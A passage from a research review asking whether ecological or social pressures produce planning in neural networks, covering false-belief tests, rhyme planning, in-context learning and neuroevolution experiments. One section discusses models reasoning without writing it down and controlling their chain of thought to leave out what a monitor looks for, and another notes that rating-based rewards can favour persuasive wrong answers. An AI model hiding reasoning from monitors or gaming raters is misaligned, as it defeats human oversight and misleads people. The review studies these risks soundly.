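Newer studies build controls for shallow cues into the stories. For *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 openly available models 192 passages based on 12 scenarios. In half of the passages, the main character sees an object being moved. Every passage mentions both of the object's locations twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the first or last location mentioned. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two locations.

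In 14 of the 41 models, the character's knowledge shifted these probabilities significantly, always in the right direction. The best models chose the right location in 74.5 percent of passages, compared with 82.7 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The average across all models was 56.4 percent. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. The largest models in the main sample included the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, so these scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

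The study also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of this bias in people fell within the range for the models, so patterns in language could account for it. What the character knew had a larger effect on people than on any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language could explain some of people's sensitivity to others' beliefs, but that these models don't account for all of it.

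*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) shows why controls are important. It tested a 3-billion-parameter model on characters' beliefs about colours. The model was right 94 percent of the time when a story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but only 28 percent of the time when the story mentioned two. This was worse than guessing, because the model tended to give the true colour instead of the one the character believed was true.

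Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same 192 passages to find when this ability appears in training. They tested saved copies of models from two families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve either. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did, but only late in pretraining. This is what one would expect if tracking beliefs reduces the loss only slightly and networks first learn regularities that reduce it more.

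At the end of the main pretraining stage, those two models scored above chance on false beliefs if the last sentence contained a verb such as "thinks", and below chance if it did not. Further training on instructions and preferred answers improved the larger model most on passages without the verb. It had generally learned to report plain facts, such as where an object was, earlier in training. But its answers were not fully coherent. When asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was, the model still answered differently depending on whether the other character had seen the move.

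### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and her colleagues looked inside two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, to find out how they solve simple false-belief stories. They compared beliefs with two other things that can go out of date, photographs and copied lists in Python. A photograph of a food truck still shows the old street after the truck has moved. The code `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

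The researchers studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran the model on two matched prompts, replaced one head's output on the second prompt with its output on the first, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Qwen, which has 48 layers, the heads that affected whether the model treated the belief as out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Another set, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When both the belief's status and the answer changed, the pattern of effects closely matched the sum of the patterns from changing each alone (r = 0.98).

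Mostly the same heads tracked outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and copied variables. To test whether these heads used a common signal, the researchers measured how the heads' outputs changed when something was out of date, then added that change to prompts of another kind. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of a signal taken from the same kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
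|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal taken from beliefs did. In another test, the researchers removed the signal for an outdated belief just before the last retrieval heads. Those heads then attended mainly to the object's current location instead of its old one.

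In people, the brain's right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many neuroscientists take as a sign of machinery specialized for social reasoning. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialization in the models, though they could not rule it out. They tested only simple stories built on three templates, and more complicated stories might involve other mechanisms.

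Their result complicates the argument that pretraining exerts social pressure. Stories about mistaken people may have helped produce these heads, but so may computer code, or any text in which a record differs from the facts. Dunbar and Shultz regard cleverness about food as a by-product of social intelligence, whereas in these models a social skill could be the by-product of a general method for tracking old and new values. That method is also closer to memory than to planning, because it retrieves something already mentioned in the text.

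### Words chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* recounts that the researchers found an internal feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the word. When they altered such features, the model changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

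*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines planning by these two effects. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a suitable lead-in. The study tested for both kinds of planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In one test, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely noun is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching off such features made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many of the mistakes. Mid-sized models had parts of the same mechanism, but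 it worked unreliably.

The models planned much less in couplets. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The model seemed to represent the required sound but to choose a word with that sound only near the end of the line. In ordinary prose, the larger models could sometimes prepare for a word a little in advance, for example by writing "in the" before "night".

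Probes show a similar trend with size. *Where's the Plan?* measured how much better a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3 models, this advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Among Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, only the largest in each family showed a clear advantage. A model might not use the information that a probe finds at the line break.

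Pretraining can favour this kind of lookahead even though it rewards accurate prediction rather than good writing. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses earlier words to suit it, so a network that guesses the rhyme early can predict those words better. In training, the guess is a forecast of the poet's plan. When the model later writes its own couplet, the same guess helps determine which word it writes, and so works as a plan. The distinction between modelling a planner and being one is therefore less sharp than it first appears, at least for plans a few words long. It doesn't follow that the model has a lasting goal beyond the poem.

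Teacher forcing, a feature of pretraining, may weaken the pressure to look ahead. The model predicts each word from the real text before it, whatever it predicted earlier. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" incurs a small loss on that word, but is then given the correct "an" before it predicts the next one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that planning appears mainly in larger models because it is hard to learn and models first learn simpler ways of reducing the loss. It also found separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes, so these models seem to have learned to plan piecemeal.

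### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can check this text, known as a chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan, but the check fails if the model can do the same reasoning internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and related this ability to their pretraining.

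OpenAI measured pretraining by perplexity, which is *e*<sup>*L*</sup> when the loss *L* uses natural logarithms. A model with an average loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, as if it had to choose each token from seven or eight equally likely ones. OpenAI found that lower perplexity is associated with better unwritten reasoning, and that some architecture changes also improve such reasoning. The company concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

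*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The post cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers more than once for each token. The Sokoban agent also ran its layers repeatedly, and it planned better with more runs.

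Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. If the correlation holds, much of the recent growth in unwritten reasoning should have come with that improvement. He also warns that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare.

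These results support the claim that better prediction brings more internal computation, and they come from much more capable models than the rhyme experiments. They don't show which texts are responsible, because perplexity averages over all of them. A network might improve its unwritten reasoning by predicting mathematical proofs, computer programs or the schemes of characters in novels. Solving a problem without written steps is also a broader ability than planning, since it includes recalling a fact or doing a sum.

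### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some researchers have a more literal reason to call language models mesa-optimizers. If a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as English words followed by their French translations, a model can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argue that networks can do this by internally running a learning algorithm that training produced only because it improved their predictions.

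The simplest case is fitting a line. Suppose the prompt gives *N* pairs of numbers (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) and then a new number, *x*<sub>q</sub>, whose partner the network has to predict. One method is to assume that *y* = *wx* and look for the *w* that minimizes the squared error

$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Gradient descent starts from a guess and moves *w* in the direction that reduces the error fastest. From *w* = 0, one step of size η gives

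$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y}_q = w x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

A simplified form of attention also computes this last sum. The layer multiplies the new number by each earlier one, then uses the products to weight the earlier answers. For example, given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new number 3, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With η = 0.4 and *N* = 2, the prediction is 6, which fits the pattern *y* = 2*x*. More layers can carry out more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues report that trained networks matched this construction.

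*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts experiments of this kind as evidence that networks can contain learned optimizers for simple problems. It also reports that researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks use, even for fitting lines, and that nobody had established which objectives a network trained on ordinary language might optimize this way.

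The example is hard to classify under the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The calculation reduces an error, so it is optimization in the ordinary mathematical sense. But no part of the layer lists candidate values of *w* or stores the squared error as a score for comparing them. The same sum can be described just as accurately as an average of earlier answers weighted by similarity, which people would not normally call a search. The Sokoban agent was similarly hard to classify, because its preference for joining boxes to targets was built into the way it extended paths.

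The objective is also harmless by itself. The layer fits the examples in the prompt, which is what training rewarded, and it selects a prediction formula rather than an action in the world. A network can therefore meet a loose version of Hubinger and colleagues' definition without pursuing a goal its developers didn't choose.

In-context learning fits Nisioti and colleagues' account of when learning is useful, if each document counts as a lifetime. In chemistry papers and novels alike, the names, subject and style differ between documents but mostly persist within each one, so a network predicts the text better if it learns them from earlier in the document.

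### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers then use reinforcement learning to train pretrained models to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the training of reasoning models as bringing out the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

This stage removes several differences between pretraining and animal life. The model now writes its own text and receives a reward for the result, so an early mistake stays in place and affects everything after it, like a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that such training may put more pressure on models to plan, though the study did not test this.

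The pressure can also become more directly social. If the reward depends on people's ratings, or on a network trained to predict those ratings, the model can earn more reward by anticipating how a judge will react, and a persuasive wrong answer may score well. Generated problems with automatic checking don't create this pressure. In self-play, the model faces an opponent that adapts. The mixture of ecological and social demands therefore varies widely between kinds of reinforcement learning.

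But more pressure to plan does not necessarily lead to more planning inside the network, because a model that can write out intermediate steps has less need to hold them internally, just as a person with pencil and paper has less need for mental arithmetic. OpenAI links unwritten reasoning mainly to perplexity and architecture. It links reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to a model's ability to control what its written chain of thought contains. A model with that ability could work out a plan partly in writing and still leave out the part a monitor is looking for.

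## Experiments that set ecological or social pressure on evolved networks

Neuroevolution shapes neural networks by simulated mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. Researchers can use it to put a population of networks under one kind of pressure for thousands of generations and see whether larger networks evolve. In such experiments, social dilemmas have sometimes favoured larger networks, while changing seasons have mostly favoured smaller ones. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they varied both pressures and also looked for plans inside the networks, but the existing experiments suggest how to design one.

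### Putting a price on size

A run starts with a population of random networks. Each performs a task, its score determines its fitness, and fitter networks leave more offspring. Mutations change the strengths of the offspring's connections and sometimes add or remove a connection or a node (an artificial neuron). If size costs nothing, networks can swell simply because mutations add parts faster than they remove them. Many researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

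$$w = \text{task score} - c\,n$$

Here *w* is fitness, *n* is the number of parts and *c* is the penalty for each part. An extra part should then spread only if it raises the score by more than *c*. The penalty represents the energy that a large brain uses. The Sokoban and hide-and-seek experiments had no such penalty, because the researchers fixed the size of each network before training.

### Repeated dilemmas

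In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved networks that played one of two games. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives a player's payoff.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 1 | 2 |

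In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always scores higher than cooperating, so nobody should cooperate. In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so some cooperation should persist even without repetition (about 23 percent in these simulations). Because the same two networks played many rounds, each could also respond to the other's earlier moves.

A network received its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. It could evolve up to ten computing nodes and ten memory nodes between input and output. Each memory node stored the last value of one computing node and fed it back in the next round. A network with neither kind of node repeated its first move for the whole game.

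Each population had 50 networks, and every network played every other. Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for the number of nodes. The researchers ran ten populations for each game, each for 50,000 generations. They measured selection for nodes by the covariance between fitness and node number. If we ignore mutation, this gives the change in the average number of nodes from one generation to the next:

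$$\Delta \bar n = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, n)}{\bar w}$$

Suppose half the networks have two nodes and a fitness of 4, and the other half have four nodes and a fitness of 5. The covariance between number of nodes and fitness is 0.5 and the average fitness is 4.5, so the average number of nodes rises by 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, from 3 to 3.11.

Selection for nodes was strongest as cooperation rose above the level expected in a single round. Only some opponents were then worth cooperating with, and a network needed nodes to distinguish them from the rest. When cooperation became common, networks that always cooperated could also spread. Defectors and networks with more devious strategies then exploited them, cooperation fell, and the cycle began again.

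The evolved strategies were often more complex than the textbook ones. Many networks resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, but retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats a move that scored well, but stopped cooperating with opponents that nearly always defected. Some cooperated at first and then switched to defecting. The table gives the rank correlation between how common a strategy was and how strongly selection favoured extra nodes.

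| Strategy | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation below 50% | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like tit-for-tat | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| Like Pavlov | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.32 |

When there was enough cooperation, responsive strategies made additional nodes more valuable. McNally and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which no single strategy is best and complex strategies select for others that can beat them. This resembles Humphrey's ratchet because the rivals belong to one breeding population, but the pressure came and went with the cycles in cooperation instead of rising steadily.

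The result gives the social intelligence hypothesis only limited support. Some of the selection probably favored the ability to respond at all, which takes only one node. The networks also received only past payoffs as input, and a strategy such as tit-for-tat needs memory but no lookahead.

McNally's experiment had no ecological condition to compare with the social ones. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, made such a comparison with equations instead of networks. In his model, *n* group members who each make an effort *x* achieve a joint effort of

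$$X = n^{\alpha}x$$

where α is their ability to collaborate. Eight members who each contribute 1 achieve 2.8 if α is 0.5, 8 if it is 1, and about 12 if it is 1.2. In "us versus nature" games, such as defence against predators, a group needs a certain absolute effort to succeed. In "us versus them" games it only has to do better than other groups. Collaborative ability evolved under a much broader range of conditions in contests between groups, because a small advantage over the neighbours was useful even when everyone was contributing little. Against nature, better collaboration was hardly any use until members were already making a substantial effort.

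By contrast, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* found that brains in a model of human ancestors expanded when a larger share of the challenges was ecological and when learning kept bringing substantial returns, perhaps because of accumulated culture. Individuals in the model get energy by foraging alone or with a partner, outsmarting another individual, or joining a partner to outsmart another pair. The two models don't strictly conflict, since the earlier one is about collaboration and this one is about brain size. Neither shows what kind of computation the extra ability involves.

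### Whether group size measures social difficulty

In *The meaning of social complexity*, Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025) tested whether group size is a good proxy for the difficulty of social life. They simulated 200 species that differed only in group size (10 to 100 animals), the number of partners each animal dealt with (4 to 64), and the number of encounters in its lifetime (100 to 500).

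In each encounter, two animals competed for a resource and each chose to fight or hold back. If both fought, the stronger won, and the fight harmed the loser three times as much as the winner. Animals did not know their own strength, but they could see their opponent's and remember earlier fights. An animal held back if it remembered losing to an opponent weaker than the current one. Memory evolved over 15,000 generations, and extra memory improved an animal's choices but reduced its fitness.

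Across all 200 species, memory increased with group size, number of partners and number of encounters. In smaller samples these links could vanish or reverse:

- Among the 40 species with only 100 encounters in a lifetime, group size had no significant link with memory. Among those with 500 encounters, the correlation was 0.59.
- Among the 100 species with at least 16 partners, the number of partners no longer mattered.
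- In a selection of 28 species, where those with many partners had few encounters each, memory fell as encounters increased.

Social life was the only possible cause of the differences in this model, yet group size could still fail to predict memory. DeCasien's failure to find a link between group size and brain size in primates is therefore weaker evidence against social explanations than it first appears. But Lein and colleagues chose their subsets to show that this can happen, so the simulation doesn't establish that it happened in primates. Defenders of the social hypothesis could also explain away any negative result by blaming the measure. To avoid this, researchers would have to say in advance which mental task a social setting makes harder. Even in their simple model, Lein and colleagues could not derive a formula for social complexity.

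An earlier experiment with evolved networks also suggests that larger groups do not always make a task more demanding. In *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018) evolved agents alone or in groups of 18, 36, 54 or 72. The agents earned a reward for passing through a gate between two rooms and received a small penalty whenever they shared a square with another agent. After 10,000 generations, agents from groups of 36 had the most interconnected networks and performed best in groups of other sizes. The researchers suggest that the task was easy for lone agents, and that agents in the largest groups could use the crowd to find their way.

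Whales and dolphins show a similar pattern. However, every group in the experiment consisted of clones, which had to avoid colliding but had no reason to deceive one another or form alliances. Crowding also changed both the difficulty of the task and its social demands.

### Foraging through the seasons

Some biologists think that large brains evolved to help animals cope with changing conditions, an idea called the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) tested the two hypotheses against each other in a simulated foraging task.

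An agent moved around a grid for 100 steps, eating food and avoiding poison. It recognized them by colour, and the colours changed with the season. Different populations experienced one, two, three or four seasons in each episode. In half the experiments, the energy an agent spent per step depended on the size of its network:

$$E = 0.01 \times \frac{N_{\text{current}}}{N_{\text{initial}}}$$

*N* is the number of connections plus the number of non-input nodes. A network of the original size uses 1 unit of energy in an episode, the amount in one item of food. A network twice as large uses 2, so it has to find one more item to replace the energy it uses.

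Without a penalty on size, networks grew to similar sizes however many seasons there were. Mutations could add nodes but not delete them directly, so some of this growth may have served no purpose. With a penalty, networks in the four-season world ended up smaller than those in worlds with one or two seasons. The penalty did not significantly reduce the net food that agents collected in any of the four worlds, which also suggests that much of the extra growth was useless.

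Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that seasonal agents ate less and so could not support large networks. That goes somewhat beyond their simulation, in which agents could not starve and the penalty for an extra connection did not depend on how much an agent ate. A more direct interpretation is that the benefit of extra connections was less likely to outweigh the penalty in seasonal worlds. Networks also had no need to keep track of the season. Within a run, four colours always meant food and four always meant poison, so a network could rely on a fixed list.

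In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026), the same researchers made colours harder to memorize by giving agents new ones in each trial, which they had to learn during their lives. Each season kept its colours throughout a trial in predictable worlds, while every change of season brought new colours in unpredictable ones. The penalty for size followed the same formula. The researchers also varied the populations' evolutionary history, with each population evolving for 1,100 generations along one of three routes. The table gives the number of seasons at each stage of each route.

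| Route | Generations 0–99 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seasonal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sudden change | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Across 20 runs for each combination of route and predictability, changing environments did not reliably favour larger networks. Networks that evolved in them from the start shrank over the early generations. Once the seasons began, networks also shrank in populations that had first evolved in a static environment, but most of these populations still had larger networks at the end. This was true after both sudden and gradual changes in unpredictable worlds, but only after a sudden change in predictable ones.

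Heesom-Green and colleagues therefore suggest that large brains evolve in stable places, where food is easy to get, and later help animals colonize changeable ones. This would explain why some studies of birds find large brains in variable habitats even if those habitats did not select for them. It also fits Grabowski and colleagues' warning against comparing primate brains only with how primates live today.

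The evidence that static worlds favoured growth is very weak. The rank correlation between generation and network size there was 0.037, so generation accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation in size rank. A correlation that small can be statistically significant only with thousands of data points, and successive generations of one population are not independent. A safer interpretation is that networks in static worlds stayed about the same size while those in seasonal worlds shrank. If so, some of the later difference could be a delay, because populations that switched suddenly had spent 200 fewer generations under the pressure to shrink. Running all the populations for much longer would show whether the gap closes.

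Evolving first under stable conditions also improved the agents' foraging in unpredictable worlds, but not in predictable ones. The larger networks may have caused this improvement, or the agents may have evolved better learning rules while conditions were stable. Removing connections from the larger networks and retesting them would help to separate these explanations.

### Harder decisions

A constant environment can still be difficult. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) evolved agents that had to decide which of two sources was sending them signals. Each signal was two binary digits. One source mostly sent 0 then 1, and the other mostly sent 1 then 0. The researchers made the task harder by making the sources more alike.

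In the easiest version, one source sends 01 with a probability of 81 percent at full strength and the other with a probability of 1 percent, so a single 01 favours the first source by 81 to 1. In the hardest version, the probabilities are 36 and 16 percent, so a single 01 favours the first source by only 2.25 to 1. An agent then needs a lead of six signals to be at least as sure as it would be after one signal in the easiest version, since 2.25<sup>5</sup> is about 58 and 2.25<sup>6</sup> is about 130.

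The networks started with 25 to 30 connections. After 10,000 generations, those with the easiest task had 15 to 20, those with a medium task had 25 to 30, and those with the hardest had close to 35 and seemed to still be growing. Agents with easy tasks relied mostly on the last few signals, while agents with hard tasks gave weight to a longer series.

These figures come from populations that had to wait 40 steps before answering. With a short wait, populations given the hardest task never became as accurate, and difficulty had less effect on size. A demanding environment may therefore fail to produce a more complex network if evolution can't find one that works.

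Unlike Heesom-Green's experiments, this one had no penalty for size, yet the networks with easy tasks still shrank. Kvam and colleagues suggest that extra connections give harmful mutations more to damage, and that networks with easy tasks can lose connections without making more mistakes. Hard tasks favoured more connections, but those connections combined past evidence. The agents had no sequence of actions to plan because they could not influence which signals arrived next.

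### When foragers can ignore one another

Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, combined environmental and social information in one foraging task. Between 30 and 70 agents searched for food among poison. Each agent carried a beacon whose brightness reflected its energy, so others could in principle follow well-fed agents. Some agents could sense the nearest item, some only the brightest beacon nearby, and some both.

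The researchers did 20,000 runs of up to 120 generations and counted how often a population produced an agent that reached a target fitness. Agents that sensed only items succeeded most often, followed by agents that sensed both items and beacons. Agents that sensed only beacons almost never succeeded, and they never did in 50 longer runs of 1,000 generations.

The task had an easy solution. About a tenth of the successful runs with items alone succeeded in the first generation, before any evolution. When food was more common, a network could do well by connecting the nearest item's position directly to its movements, without distinguishing food from poison. Beacons only gave it something extra to learn to ignore. Charterton and colleagues accept that the experiment did not answer their question about how the use of social information evolves, but it suggests that putting other agents in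 an environment creates little social pressure if a forager can succeed while ignoring them.

Other agents mattered more in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025). Agents in the simulation had no score to maximize. They needed water, energy and biomass, and those that gathered enough could produce a mutated copy of themselves. The largest worlds held more than 60,000 agents.

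On a simulated beach, agents without a compass wandered inland, could not find their way back to water and died. Their bodies left biomass on the land, and in one typical run this moved so much biomass out of the sea that the population died out. Populations with a compass evolved to travel inland, collect the biomass and return. This happened in all four runs at every world size from 256 by 256 squares upward, but less consistently in smaller worlds. Earlier generations had created both the shortage in the sea and the supply on land, so the challenge changed with the population without anyone designing a curriculum.

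In other experiments, agents could kill one another and take what their victims carried. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75 percent of their attacks killed the target. They also spent less time moving and more time eating.

These worlds combined scarce resources with competition and predation. The researchers could switch attacks on or off, but they did not test both settings across different terrains to compare the effects of attacks and terrain. They fixed the networks' size, so the experiments can't show whether either pressure favours larger networks. The networks were also small and had no memory. Following the compass inland and back may need only rules based on what the agent is carrying and which way it faces.

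### Studies that vary both worlds and partners

The closest precedents for a combined experiment use reinforcement learning instead of evolution, and most are about cooperation. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) compared training agents with many partners in one environment against training them with copies of themselves in many environments. Much of the work used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and all the methods in that game trained for 3 billion steps. Agents trained in many kitchens cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen. Varied surroundings can therefore improve a social skill, so it is risky to infer from an ability which pressure produced it.

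In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added the missing combination of many partners and many environments. In one task, two agents had to meet at either of two goals. When both the partner and the goals' positions were new, agents trained in a single environment failed. Agents trained with copies of themselves in many environments scored about half as much as agents trained with many partners in many environments.

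This is nearly a two-by-two design, but it doesn't isolate social pressure of the kind Humphrey described. The partners had finished learning before the final agent met them, so they could not adapt to it. The method that combined both kinds of variety also trained its network to predict the next state of the game. Zhang and colleagues found that the network could predict its partner's next movement, but the extra training directly encouraged this, and predicting a partner's next step is not the same as planning.

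For competitive games, *MAESTRO* (2023) selects environments and opponents together, because an opponent's weaknesses may appear only in certain environments. An experiment that varied one factor at a time could miss such combinations.

In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), defenders trained against an attacker that acted at random instead of learning used two cooperative tactics only 13.2 and 9.3 percent of the time, hardly more than untrained defenders. The paper concludes that mutual adaptation produces complex strategies. But a random attacker is also very weak, so the defenders may have learned little because the attacker was too easy to beat. A fair test needs a non-learning attacker that is as hard to beat as a learning one.

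### A two-by-two experiment

In a suitable task, two players would compete for food on a small grid, pushing crates to reach it. As in Sokoban, some pushes would be irreversible, so looking ahead would be useful in every condition, because a careless push could put food out of reach for good. The main player could use the Sokoban agent's network, which researchers already know how to examine.

| | Scripted opponent | Learning opponent |
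|---|---|---|
| **Fixed world** | One map; the opponent follows written rules | One map; the opponent trains alongside the player |
| **Varied worlds** | A new map each episode; the opponent follows written rules | A new map each episode; the opponent trains alongside the player |

Each run with a fixed world should use a different map from the same generator, so that the result does not depend on one unusual layout. The generator should reject maps that a player can win just by heading for the nearest food, and it should keep the length of the best solution similar across conditions.

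The main player should have the same network, number of steps and number of updates in all four conditions. The learning opponent needs a separate network, or the main player would gain experience from both sides of the game. To match the opponents' strength, researchers could give the scripted one an error rate and adjust it at each stage of training so that the main player scores about equally well against both opponents in the same kind of world.

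A fixed map still becomes easier as the player memorizes it, so researchers should compare networks at equal scores as well as after equal training.

The researchers could then test for planning as in the Sokoban experiments, by decoding plans, editing them and giving the networks extra time. They should test all four kinds of network on the same unfamiliar maps and against the same unfamiliar opponents. They should also test each network in conditions like those it trained in, since a network that fails on a new map may still plan on a familiar one. Because researchers using a probe could mistake a memorized route for a plan, they should also block the route and check whether the network finds another before it moves. Separate tests of memory, such as hiding food the player has already seen, would help identify the kind of ability that Milton described.

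Biologists did not write their hypotheses with this experiment in mind. Applied to planning, the hypotheses would predict the following amounts of it.

| Hypothesis | Fixed, scripted | Fixed, learning | Varied, scripted | Varied, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological pressure matters most | Low | Low | High | High |
| Social pressure matters most | Low | High | Low | High |
| Planning needs both | Low | Low | Low | High |
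| Either is enough | Low | High | High | High |
| Neither matters | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues fits the prediction that either a varied world or a learning opponent is enough to produce planning, because new maps or new tactics could each supply the variety that makes search useful. If so, adding a learning opponent would increase planning in the fixed world but make little difference in varied ones. The Sokoban agent is evidence against the idea that planning needs both, because it learned to plan on varied levels without an opponent. If all four conditions produced the same amount of planning, the network's architecture or the irreversible moves would be more likely explanations.

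Precision also depends on the number of runs. If *n* is the number of runs per condition and σ is the spread of planning scores within a condition, the standard error for the overall effect of varied worlds is σ/√*n*. The standard error for the difference in that effect between learning and scripted opponents is 2σ/√*n*. With 20 runs per condition, these are about 0.22σ and 0.45σ. Researchers would need four times as many runs to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

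Testing the effect of lasting relationships, as in Dunbar's account, would require a larger group of players who recognize one another, meet repeatedly and can exchange help. Repeating the two-by-two experiment with neuroevolution and a penalty for network size would show whether the conditions that favour planning also favour larger networks.

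## Brain size, neuron counts and parameter counts as measures of planning

Most of the animal evidence on ecological and social pressures concerns brain size. Unless animals with larger brains plan better, this evidence can't help predict which artificial networks will plan, and few researchers have directly tested whether they do. Researchers have more often tested self-control, which an animal can have without planning. In artificial networks, planning tends to increase with size, but larger networks usually also have more layers and do more computation, so size itself may not be the cause.

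### Thirty-six species and two tasks

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. It then had ten trials with a transparent tube, where it had to keep reaching in from an end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, then watched the food move from A to another container and had one chance to search in the right place.

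Absolute brain volume predicted performance across species much better than relative brain volume did. Asian elephants were an exception, with the largest brains in the sample but the lowest score on the A-not-B task.

Among primates, species that ate more kinds of food performed better, while group size and the share of fruit in the diet made no significant difference. Brain volume and dietary breadth together explained about four-fifths of the variation in performance between primate species. This favours an ecological explanation over one based on group size, but a broad diet may simply help a species to feed a large brain. MacLean and colleagues answer that dietary breadth still predicted performance after they accounted for brain volume.

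### Why self-control is not planning

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects to MacLean and colleagues calling what they measured self-control. He defines self-control as accepting a delay or extra effort to get a better reward when a worse one is also available. The cylinder contains only one reward, and reaching straight for it does not get the animal a reward any sooner. In his view, both tasks measure behavioural inhibition, and self-control is an especially demanding form of it.

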